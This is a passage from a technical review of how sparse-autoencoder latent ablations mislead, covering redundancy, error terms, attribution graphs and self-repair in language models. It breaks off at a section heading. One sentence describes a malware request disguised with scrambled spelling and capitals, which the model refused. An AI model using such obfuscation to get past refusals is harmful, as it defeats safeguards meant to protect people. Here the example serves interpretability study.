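Wide dictionaries often split a concept across latents. In a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Suppose half the test words are of each kind, and removing the relevant latent has an effect of 1 on each word. Removing either latent alone then has an average effect of 0.5, and removing both has an average effect of 1, so each looks half as important as the concept. Neither is redundant, because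 only one of them fires on any given word.

Absorption has a similar result. The word "short" begins with S, so an autoencoder could fire two latents on it, one for the word and one for the letter. It can fire only one by adding some of the S direction to the "short" latent and not firing the letter latent. In Gemma-2-2B, the "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the letter latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the probe direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from the "short" latent's contribution and ablated only the rest, the large ablation effect disappeared.

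An experimenter who ablates only the general S latent will therefore underestimate how much the model relies on first letters. To remove the first-letter information from every S word, the experimenter would have to find all the latents that have absorbed it, and ablating those latents entirely would also remove information about the words they represent.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes another pattern, called feature sharding, where several latents have similar decoder directions but fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessive forms such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction, scaled to the same length, at positions where neither latent was active. The two additions raised the logit of "aim" by 0.56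 and 0.61 on average, and their effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The two directions are therefore nearly interchangeable in that test, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.74. Such pairs are fairly common. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired.

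Splitting, absorption and sharding mostly produce latents that activate on different prompts. This makes the effect of ablating one latent look small when averaged over many prompts, but it doesn't explain why ablating an active latent does nothing on a particular prompt. In that case, something else active on the same prompt must carry the information, and it may be at another token. Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B. After layer 17, attention has already moved information about the first letter from the word to the final token, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

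Cho and colleagues report redundancy at the ablated position, based on whether a latent's word keeps roughly the same rank after ablation in the logits read directly from that layer. It did for 96–98% of latents with the LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models. They conclude that other latents compensate in LlamaScope. But the other latents' activations were fixed, so they could not respond to the ablation. The word may have kept its rank because other latents also supported it, or because the ablated latent contributed little. The full-depth comparison also used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other dictionaries mostly on Gemma, so the difference may come from the language models rather than the dictionaries.

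### How well single effects add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found that adding up one number per latent predicted the effect of removing several latents well in most of the settings they tested. They took the 16 most active latents at one token of a prompt, removed random subsets of them and kept everything else, including the error term. For each prompt, they ran 384 subsets, used 256 to fit the additive model and tested its predictions on the other 128.

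Across 18 combinations of language model and task, the additive model's predicted rankings of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual rankings. Adding a term for each pair raised this to 0.996. The latents interacted to some degree in all 57 settings of model, layer and task examined. They interacted less than arbitrary directions spanning the same space. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left 2% of the variance unexplained with latents and 12% with randomly rotated directions.

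Single ablations might not have predicted the joint effects as well as these fitted values did. In the fitting data each latent is missing half the time, so its fitted value averages over runs in which other latents are missing too. Applied to the maximum of z_1 and z_2, the method would give each latent a value of 0.5 and explain two-thirds of the variance, even though removing either latent alone from the intact model has no effect.

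Larger edits interact more, which is consistent with the second-order formula. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the additive model improved in eight of nine settings. The additive model did much worse at predicting the effects of adding 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B, where it left 64% of the variance unexplained.

Researchers sometimes use "redundancy" for different patterns. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated latents in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two related latents together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and for three latents the ratio was about 0.59. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several latents at once. But the minimum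 is such a gate, and it produces a joint effect smaller than the sum, while redundant latents like those in the maximum example would produce a larger one. The ratios may be below 1 simply because one ablation had already silenced some later latents, which a second ablation could not lower further.

Cancellation between latents can also make the effect of removing them together smaller than the sum of their individual effects. When Delisle and Tan removed a cluster of 455 latents together in GPT-2, the loss rose by 2.39 nats, about half the sum of the increases from removing the 50 most damaging latents one at a time.

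The opposite pattern is well documented for attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies the heads a model uses to complete sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the store. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28. Removing those three and their eight backups lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects. Some of the backup heads may act differently once the main heads are gone, so the gap probably reflects both redundancy and self-repair.

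### Removing a whole set

Hoang and colleagues looked for latents that help Gemma-2-2B follow patterns set up in the prompt. They selected latents that fired at the final token in at least 90% of examples and in nearly all prompt families, then removed each set at that token while keeping the error term. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly their latents fired. The table gives the results for a TopK dictionary on prompts that the unedited model answered correctly.

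| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy, selected set | Accuracy, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching trigger words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected sets also did more damage than the random ones in the eight other combinations of task and dictionary. In the mildest case, a ReLU dictionary on the copying task, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points.

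The drop from 100% to 18.4% shows that the model depends on the nine latents as a set, but not how much each one contributes. One latent could account for the whole drop, each could account for about nine points, or any single latent could be dispensable as long as the other eight remain. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't mean every latent is individually necessary.

Removing each latent from the intact model, and restoring each one to the model with all nine removed, would narrow this down. But if any two of three latents are enough, neither removing one nor restoring one changes anything, so both experiments would miss their effect.

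Measuring only accuracy can also make independent latents look redundant. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and each of nine latents contributes 0.4 to that lead. Removing one latent leaves the answer correct, while removing all nine cuts the lead by 3.6 and makes the answer wrong. The latents then seem to matter only together, even though their effects on the logits add exactly. Joint ablations are easier to interpret when the researcher also reports a continuous measure.

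The same caution applies when a joint ablation does little. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines latents in layer 9 of GPT-2, each of which responds to a particular name. Removing one latent lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that latent's name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. With fifteen removed together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. But if each latent affects only its own name, most of the fifteen are irrelevant to any one prompt. The model may have stayed correct because the correct name led by more than 0.67 logits.

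### Replacing a latent with its counterparts in another dictionary

If dictionaries often split each other's latents, several latents from one dictionary should be able to replace a single latent from another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three settings, it trains five autoencoders from different random seeds and pairs their latents one to one so that the decoder directions agree as closely as possible overall. It then ablates a latent and its match in separate runs. The match passes if the two effects differ by at most half the effect of ablating the original latent.

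The study also tests two replacements built from several latents. The first adds up to eight latents one at a time, each being the latent that brings the total contribution closest to the original latent's. The other is a weighted sum of every latent in the second dictionary. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs pass.

| Setting | Matched latent | Up to eight latents | Weighted sum of all latents |
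|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

Single matches therefore passed in 12%, 41% and 70% of cases. None passed when the study shuffled the matches among the trained latents, so the successes aren't due to a lenient test. But sets of latents hardly improved on single matches. Among the pairs that matched poorly, even the weighted sum passed at most 11 times in any setting.

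Simple splitting would produce more rescues than this. If one latent in the first dictionary were the sum of three in the second, adding up those three would reproduce the effect of ablating it. Many of the failures more likely occur because the second autoencoder divides the same vectors differently, with latents that fire on different parts of the image. A sum of those latents with fixed weights can't recreate the original firing pattern.

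Two latents with similar decoder directions can still contribute differently if they fire differently across tokens. With decoder directions of length 1, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first latent's squared contribution, is 1 + r² − 2rcρ. Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of the second latent's overall activation size to the first's. With c = 0.96, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the result is 0.46, well above the study's limit of 0.25. This quantity predicted nearly all the outcomes without running the later layers.

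These image dictionaries averaged 76 to 552 active latents per token, often far more than the language-model dictionaries in most ablation studies, so the pass rates may not apply to them.

### Steering instead of ablating

Some researchers respond to redundancy by no longer ablating latents one at a time. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that distinguish Gemma-3-4B-IT's usual assistant voice from the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers associated with it. They say this is because other latents may carry parts or copies of the same information, and because the model can read it from more than one token.

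They therefore used steering, adding or subtracting a latent's decoder direction at every token, scaled to twice the latent's peak activation. Steering can change the behaviour even if other latents already carry the same information. For each latent, they generated 72 responses to 12 prompts, and a language model judged what had changed.

However, steering tests whether pushing along a direction can produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on the latent. A latent that the model never uses could also pass the steering test and fail the ablation test. Danilov and colleagues don't report numbers for their preliminary check, and they didn't ablate related latents together, which would have tested their explanation directly.

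As a control, they steered with 50 random directions per layer, and 72% of these at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22 passed the test for a consistent effect. Strong steering can therefore easily change the text even when the direction is random. Most of these effects were hard to characterise, and none made a character behave like the assistant, whereas some of the real latents did. The specific effects of the real latents are therefore more convincing than the fact that they had some effect.

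### Choosing which latents to remove together

Testing every combination of latents quickly becomes impractical. With 64 latents active on a token, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to test by some rule, and most rules favour certain kinds of latent.

Ranking latents by gradient or individual effect finds those that matter on their own, so it tends to miss redundant ones. If the output is z_1 + z_2 − z_1 z_2 and both activations are 1, the gradient for each latent is zero and both rank last. The highest-ranked latents may not form the best set either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) keeps the top half of a ranked set and fills the other half with random latents ranked nearby. Some of the mixed sets steered the model better than the original. With enough random draws, a few will do better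 by luck, so the better sets need a fresh test.

**Greedy search** changes the set one step at a time, so each step can account for what earlier steps removed. It can still miss inputs to OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which discards connections whose removal has little effect. Given two redundant inputs, ACDC discards one, then keeps the other because it now matters. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two inputs. A gradient-based method in the same test found neither.

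**Similarity.** Grouping latents with similar decoder directions or firing patterns is a sensible way to look for copies, but it misses pairs with unrelated directions from which later layers can read the same information. It can also exaggerate a set's importance. Nine contributions of length 1 add up to an edit of length 9 if they point the same way, but only length 3 if they are at right angles to each other. Random control sets are usually closer to the second case, even if each latent in them matches a selected one in strength. Hoang and colleagues matched their controls on firing rate and strength, which doesn't rule out this difference, but comparing the lengths of the combined edits would.

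Latents chosen because their activations predict a model's behaviour may just fire more often. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares its own latents with those chosen by HalluSAE, a method that trains a classifier to predict a model's errors. The HalluSAE latents had much larger effects on the logits but were no better at correcting errors. Their median firing rate was 58%, compared with about 0.13% for the other latents. The study matched the number of tests but not the firing rates, so it can't distinguish whether the larger effects came from a better choice of latents or from more frequent firing.

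With any of these rules, measuring a set's effect on the prompts used to choose it will also overstate the effect, because the search favours latents that happened to score well on those prompts. Ablating the set on new prompts avoids this.

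## What the error term contributes to the model's output

A latent can be redundant with the autoencoder's error term as well as with other latents. If the error term contains some of the same information as the latent and the researcher keeps the error term during the ablation, that information still reaches the later layers.

Suppose a later layer's output equals the amount of plural signal in the residual stream, up to a maximum of 1. One latent supplies 1 unit of this signal and the error supplies 0.8. Ablating the latent lowers the output from 1 to 0.8 when the error is kept and from 1 to 0 when it is left out, so leaving out the error makes the latent's measured effect five times as large.

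Leaving out the error gives the later layers an unusual vector to work with, so researchers often keep the error and accept the risk that it still carries the information they meant to remove. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, subtracts the contributions of selected latents from the residual stream at every token, which leaves any narrative information in the error in place.

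### Ablating the error itself

Marks and colleagues treat each error term as a node in the circuit, so they can ablate it or patch it from a matched prompt, as they would a latent. If replacing the error on "The teacher" with the error on "The teachers" makes "are" more likely, the error must carry information that affects the verb.

They tested how much their circuits for Pythia-70M relied on the error terms by removing either all of them or only those for the attention and MLP outputs. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did some damage. Removing the residual-stream errors as well severely disrupted the model and limited how well even large circuits could perform.

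This difference is unsurprising, since an attention or MLP output is only one of many terms in the residual stream. Errors also accumulate when researchers splice in reconstructions at many layers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes the combined errors as nearly destroying the model's performance. Ablating a latent at one layer involves only that layer's error, so these multi-layer results overstate how much leaving out the error term would hurt performance in that case.

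Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating nodes in the circuit and leaving everything else in place. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error terms intact. The error terms in Pythia-70M therefore couldn't replace the circuit's most important latents when several were missing, though they could still have partly compensated for the removal of one.

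The errors' share of the total effect depends on the autoencoder. Marks and colleagues noticed that this share was generally smaller in circuits built with better autoencoders, and suggested using it to measure autoencoder quality.

### Errors and verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied what the residual-stream errors do in Gemma-2-2B. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders and prompts such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girl", not the nearer "assistants". As in Pythia-70M, removing the residual-stream errors did much more damage than removing the attention and MLP errors.

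Faithfulness measures the damage as the share of the gap in output between the model with everything set to its mean and the full model that a circuit closes. The output here is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Kutsyk and colleagues computed faithfulness for each prompt and averaged the results, which gave far too much weight to prompts where this gap was small. For example, if the logit difference is 0.6 for the full model, 0.5 for the all-mean model and 1.0 for the circuit, faithfulness is (1.0 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 5, even though the three values differ by at most half a logit.

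To avoid such outliers, they kept only the prompts where the full model's lead exceeded 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Few individual prompts had a faithfulness near even the lower average, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. The original definition averages the output measure over the prompts before dividing, which makes it less sensitive to a few tiny denominators.

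In the circuit Marks and colleagues published for this task, the most important errors were at the last token and formed a chain through successive layers towards a latent for plural subjects at layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the model builds up its representation of a plural subject over several layers. The autoencoders at the earlier layers might have no latent for the unfinished representation, so it would end up in the error. They call this cross-layer superposition, following earlier work at Anthropic.

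If the errors matter only because they help produce particular latents, restoring those latents should undo the damage from removing the errors. Kutsyk and colleagues replaced the last token's residual-stream errors with their means at every layer except the final two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then set selected latents back to their activations in the unmodified run.

Restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring one latent wasn't enough, and restoring latents only at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

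The restored latents evidently contain much of what the model needs to choose the verb. Whether the errors normally help compute them is less clear. These latents may already represent the subject's number by layer 18, in which case restoring them could recover the correct verb after almost any earlier disruption. A useful control would disrupt the earlier layers with random edits of the same size, then restore the same latents.

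Kutsyk and colleagues also tried setting the errors to zero. Restoration worked better than when they used the mean, although they had expected zeros to push the model further from its normal state. Restoring the top 100 latents in layers 16–19 brought faithfulness to 1.0.

Without any restoration, zeroing the errors in a few adjacent layers did more harm than replacing them with their means. For latents, the choice between zeros and means made much less difference. A mean preserves whatever is common to all the prompts in the task, so this is rough evidence that the errors carry more information about the task in general, such as the position of the noun, than the latents do.

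The errors in layers 11–18 seem to matter most. Replacing the errors in all eight of these layers with their means reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. In windows of eight layers, removing errors did more harm than removing sets of latents with larger total estimated effects. But the later layers may compensate differently for the two kinds of edit, and the sets of latents are an imperfect control for a single dense vector.

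An alternative explanation is that the errors might contain ordinary features that the dictionaries never learned. Kutsyk and colleagues find this somewhat unsatisfying, because about a dozen successive autoencoders would all have missed features needed for a common grammatical task. They also consider whether the errors contain mechanisms left over from earlier in training that are now partly redundant, but removing the errors does more damage than would be expected if they were only a backup.

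Removing the errors probably does some of its damage by producing a vector so unusual that the later layers can't compute their normal latents, whatever information the errors contained. But this doesn't easily explain why replacing the errors with those from a matched prompt made the other verb form more likely. If the errors only kept the vectors in their normal range, swapping in equally normal errors shouldn't favour the other verb. This suggests that the error can carry information about the subject's number to later layers even when a latent has been ablated.

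Kutsyk and colleagues hoped to test cross-layer superposition with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, but couldn't train satisfactory ones. They found that linear probes could read simple facts from the error, such as who was speaking in a prompt. Their first probes seemed to work better on the error than on the residual stream. The advantage disappeared when they fitted the probes with a better method, so information is probably not especially easy to read from the error.

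### Does the error matter more than its size suggests?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared two replacements for a model's activation vector: its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and a random vector at the same distance from the original. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2–4.5 times as much as the random vectors, measured by average KL divergence, and Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological. The gap varied widely between tokens, and shrunken activations didn't explain it.

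On this evidence, leaving out the error would be much more disruptive than its length suggests. But this conclusion depends on random changes being a fair comparison. Real residual-stream vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction.

Suppose the output depends on only one of 768 directions, and 10% of the natural variation lies along it. A random change of length 1 has an average squared component of 1/768 in that direction, while a change of the same length that follows the natural variation has an average of 0.1. For small changes, the second would therefore produce an average KL divergence about 77 times as large.

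*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated Gurnee's experiment with a better baseline. Lee and Heimersheim generated two random vectors with the same means and covariances as real residual-stream vectors, and used the difference between them as the direction of the change. An earlier study had instead subtracted the original vector from a random one. That comparison was unfair because subtracting the original vector partly deletes it, which does more harm than most changes of the same length.

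With the new baseline, the errors no longer looked abnormal. At layer 6, reconstructions from dictionaries of different sparsity changed the output about as much as the matched random changes. Using differences between two real vectors gave similar results. But the agreement varied considerably between layers, so the baseline doesn't fully explain the errors' effect on the output.

These results suggest that leaving out the error disturbs the model about as much as a typical difference between two texts' activations, scaled to the same length as the error, so the error is not harmless. Gurnee's measurements of the damage are still valid, but instead of something peculiar about the errors, the explanation is now that the random perturbations used for comparison have a mild effect.

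Lee and Heimersheim used the same baseline to test whether latents point in directions that matter to the model. They pushed the residual stream along the decoder directions of latents that weren't firing. All the dictionaries' directions had larger effects than completely random ones, but only some had larger effects than the matched baseline. The effects were larger for dictionaries with fewer active latents per token.

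Latents from the end-to-end dictionaries of Braun and colleagues did not have larger effects than latents from ordinary dictionaries, even though the end-to-end training objective depends on the output. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that this is because the end-to-end latents' directions are spread more evenly through the space. The error directions of these dictionaries were also unusual, in that pushing along them had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the KL divergence rose steeply. The average distance between two real activation vectors at this layer is about 82. End-to-end training can therefore leave large errors that barely affect the output, so the length of an error does not reliably indicate its importance.

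In general, the output changed little for short pushes and faster for longer ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found this flat region around real vectors but not around synthetic ones made by combining latents, even when the combinations had realistic statistics. If reconstructions resemble the synthetic vectors in this respect, an ablation that starts from a reconstruction could have a larger effect than the same ablation with the error kept, because the output would be more sensitive to small changes.

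### Two parts of the error

The disagreement about Gurnee's result is partly about whether errors consist of missing features or mistakes made by the autoencoder. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two by writing the error as

e = Bh + c + n,

where the matrix B and the offset c give the best linear prediction of the error from the original vector h, and n is the remainder. They call Bh + c the linear error and n the nonlinear error.

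If a dictionary has no latents for some direction, the error contains h's component along that direction, which is a linear function of h. For example, if h = (x, y) and the dictionary reconstructs only x, the error is (0, y), and a linear map predicts it perfectly. Parts of the error that depend on which latents cross their thresholds are much harder to predict with a linear map.

Engels and colleagues fitted the linear map on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. Across dictionaries for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 15–72% of the variance of the error, typically about half. If the prediction only corrected for reconstructions that were too short, it would point in the same direction as the original vector. Its cosine similarity with that vector was only about 0.5, so it captured more than a difference in length.

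In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error when the number of active latents was held fixed. This fits the idea that the linear part contains features that a larger dictionary could learn. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The linear-error autoencoder left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear one, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are fairly small, so the split probably doesn't separate missing features from mistakes very cleanly.

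Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's output. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues spliced in the reconstruction plus one part of the error at a time. Each part recovered some of the lost cross-entropy performance, roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. Experimenters therefore can't safely ignore the nonlinear error as noise.

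Missing features in the linear part of the error can supply the same information as the ablated latent, making that latent's effect look too small. The nonlinear part may instead offset inaccuracies in the latent's contribution. Suppose a latent contributes 3 units of its decoder direction when the residual stream contains only 2. The error then contains −1 unit. Subtracting the latent's full contribution while keeping the error leaves −1 unit in the vector, so the ablation removes more than the residual stream contained.

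Splitting the errors in Gemma-2-2B into linear and nonlinear parts would also help distinguish the explanations that Kutsyk and colleagues considered. If restoring only the linear part recovered the correct verb, missing information would be a more likely explanation than an unusual vector. An unusual vector would be more likely if only the nonlinear part helped.

Changing dictionaries may not avoid a large error on a difficult prompt, because Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. Searching more thoroughly for the best latent activations reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

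Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeSAE* that replacing a model's original vectors with reconstructions, which omit the error term, can improve next-token prediction. They trained one TopK autoencoder on vectors from layers 3–11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used gradients to find the layer most relevant to the prediction and substituted the reconstruction only at that layer. With 64 active latents, this lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK autoencoder at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10.

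Zeng and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder removes parts of the vector that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, they choose the layer where they insert the reconstruction using the gradient for the actual next token, which the model doesn't know when it makes its prediction. Some of the improvement may come from that choice, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary error terms are harmful.

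### The errors' share of influence in attribution graphs

Researchers also use error terms with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. The error is the difference between an MLP layer's real output and the transcoders' prediction.

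When Ameisen and colleagues left out all these errors by replacing every MLP layer in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The original model had predicted the next token correctly on all the test prompts, but with less than 80% confidence.

To explain one prompt, they therefore add that prompt's errors back and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The resulting model reproduces the original outputs exactly. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

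Because the errors stay fixed, part of an ablation's effect can be lost at later layers of this replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the changes that edits caused in the two models. One layer after the edit, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they diverged further over later layers. Fixed attention and normalisation also contribute to this gap.

An attribution graph shows how the tokens, latents and errors in the replacement model influence one another and the output. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher can't trace an influence back past an error.

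To measure how often this happens, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection's weight and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, adding up all the paths gives

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Two scores summarise the graph. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through latents to the prompt's tokens. The remaining influence starts at errors.

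The table gives both scores for one example prompt, using dictionaries with 10 million latents.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ greatly because longer paths have more steps where error can enter. If 80% of the input at every step comes from tokens or latents, the share that can be traced back through n steps is 0.8ⁿ. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

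A 39% share doesn't mean that ablating the errors would reduce the correct token's logit by 39%. The shares add up absolute values, but influences that push the output in opposite directions might cancel. The graphs also leave out any effect on where the attention heads attend.

Published graphs usually leave out even more of the computation, because researchers delete the less influential nodes to make the graphs readable. With the default settings, the graph for one acronym prompt had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70 when the deleted nodes were counted as errors. A larger version with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

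The errors' share also varies with the input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both rose with conversation length, so the errors' share fell. One possible reason is that longer conversations spread the computation over more latents, but the study didn't test this.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's usual text often have larger reconstruction errors and need more latents to describe them. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal latents. On a prompt like this, ablating individual latents at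 the disguised words could have little effect even if those words caused the refusal. Ablating the errors there, separately and together with the latents, would show whether the errors contained the missing information.

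## Self-repair by later layers

Later layers can also make up for an ablated latent by changing what they write to the residual stream. This self-repair makes the ablation's effect on the output smaller than the latent's own contribution.

### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because every later component runs again on the edited residual stream. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every later component kept producing its original output. Since each component only adds to the residual stream, the final residual vector would then be the original minus z_j d_j.

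Let S be the number that the final normalisation divides by in the original run, and let w_i be the unembedding vector for token i, with the normalisation's fixed weights multiplied in. If S also keeps its original value, zeroing the latent changes the logit of token i by

direct effect = −z_j (d_j·w_i) / S.

The dot product of the latent's decoder direction with each token's unembedding vector shows which tokens the latent directly promotes or suppresses, without a second run of the model. For the difference between two logits, the researcher uses the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors.

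Suppose z_j = 10, d_j·w_i = 4 and S = 20, so the direct effect is −2.0 logits. The researcher then ablates the latent in the usual way, and the logit falls by only 1.2. The difference is

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8,

so the later computation offset 40% of the direct effect.

To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researcher stores the output of every later head and MLP layer in both runs, projects the change in each output onto w_i and divides by S. The resulting values add up to the self-repair, apart from a remainder from the change in the final normalisation.

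The difference between the direct and total effects is a net figure, because later components that depended on the latent may lower the logit further while others restore it. If one component restores 0.8 logits and another removes 0.8, the direct and total effects are equal and comparing them does not detect the repair.

The comparison also works only at the position where the model makes the prediction. Only attention carries information between positions, so a latent ablated at an earlier token has a direct effect of exactly zero on the final prediction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latents at "dog" and measured the logits several tokens later, the whole effect came through later layers, so the formula would count all of that damage as negative self-repair.

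### Three discoveries

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* while checking that they hadn't missed anything. They were studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

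To look for more heads of this kind, they ablated all the name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its mean over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names. The right name's lead fell by only 5%. They then measured direct effects again with the name movers still ablated, and found other heads now promoting the right name. They called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers.

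*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this change on the same task. Removing the name movers raised the backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the lead fell by only 0.28. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads preserves the answer. But their direct contribution had risen by about 1.11 logits, and freezing them should have lowered the lead by that much. Other components therefore probably offset part of the loss too.

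In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given person played. They ablated whole attention or MLP layers at the final token by substituting the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the model's original top token relative to the average logit.

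The researchers expected an ablation's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers. Instead, the direct effect was larger in most layers and on most prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. Compensation was incomplete on average for every layer after the 13th.

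Removing a whole layer is a drastic edit and factual prompts are a narrow test, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token, using a million tokens for most models. In models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, many heads in later layers had smaller total effects than direct effects.

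The repair was partial, since ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit on average. Even for the same head, it varied between tokens from almost none to more than the direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing a head that promoted the correct token made the model predict that token more strongly. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the total effect.

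Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "later layers repair 70% of a head's effect". Percentages are also unstable when the direct effect is small. If a latent has a direct effect of −0.01 and a total effect of +0.05, the repair is 600%, although both effects are tiny. Dividing the summed repair over many tokens by the summed direct effect avoids giving such cases too much weight.

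### Normalisation

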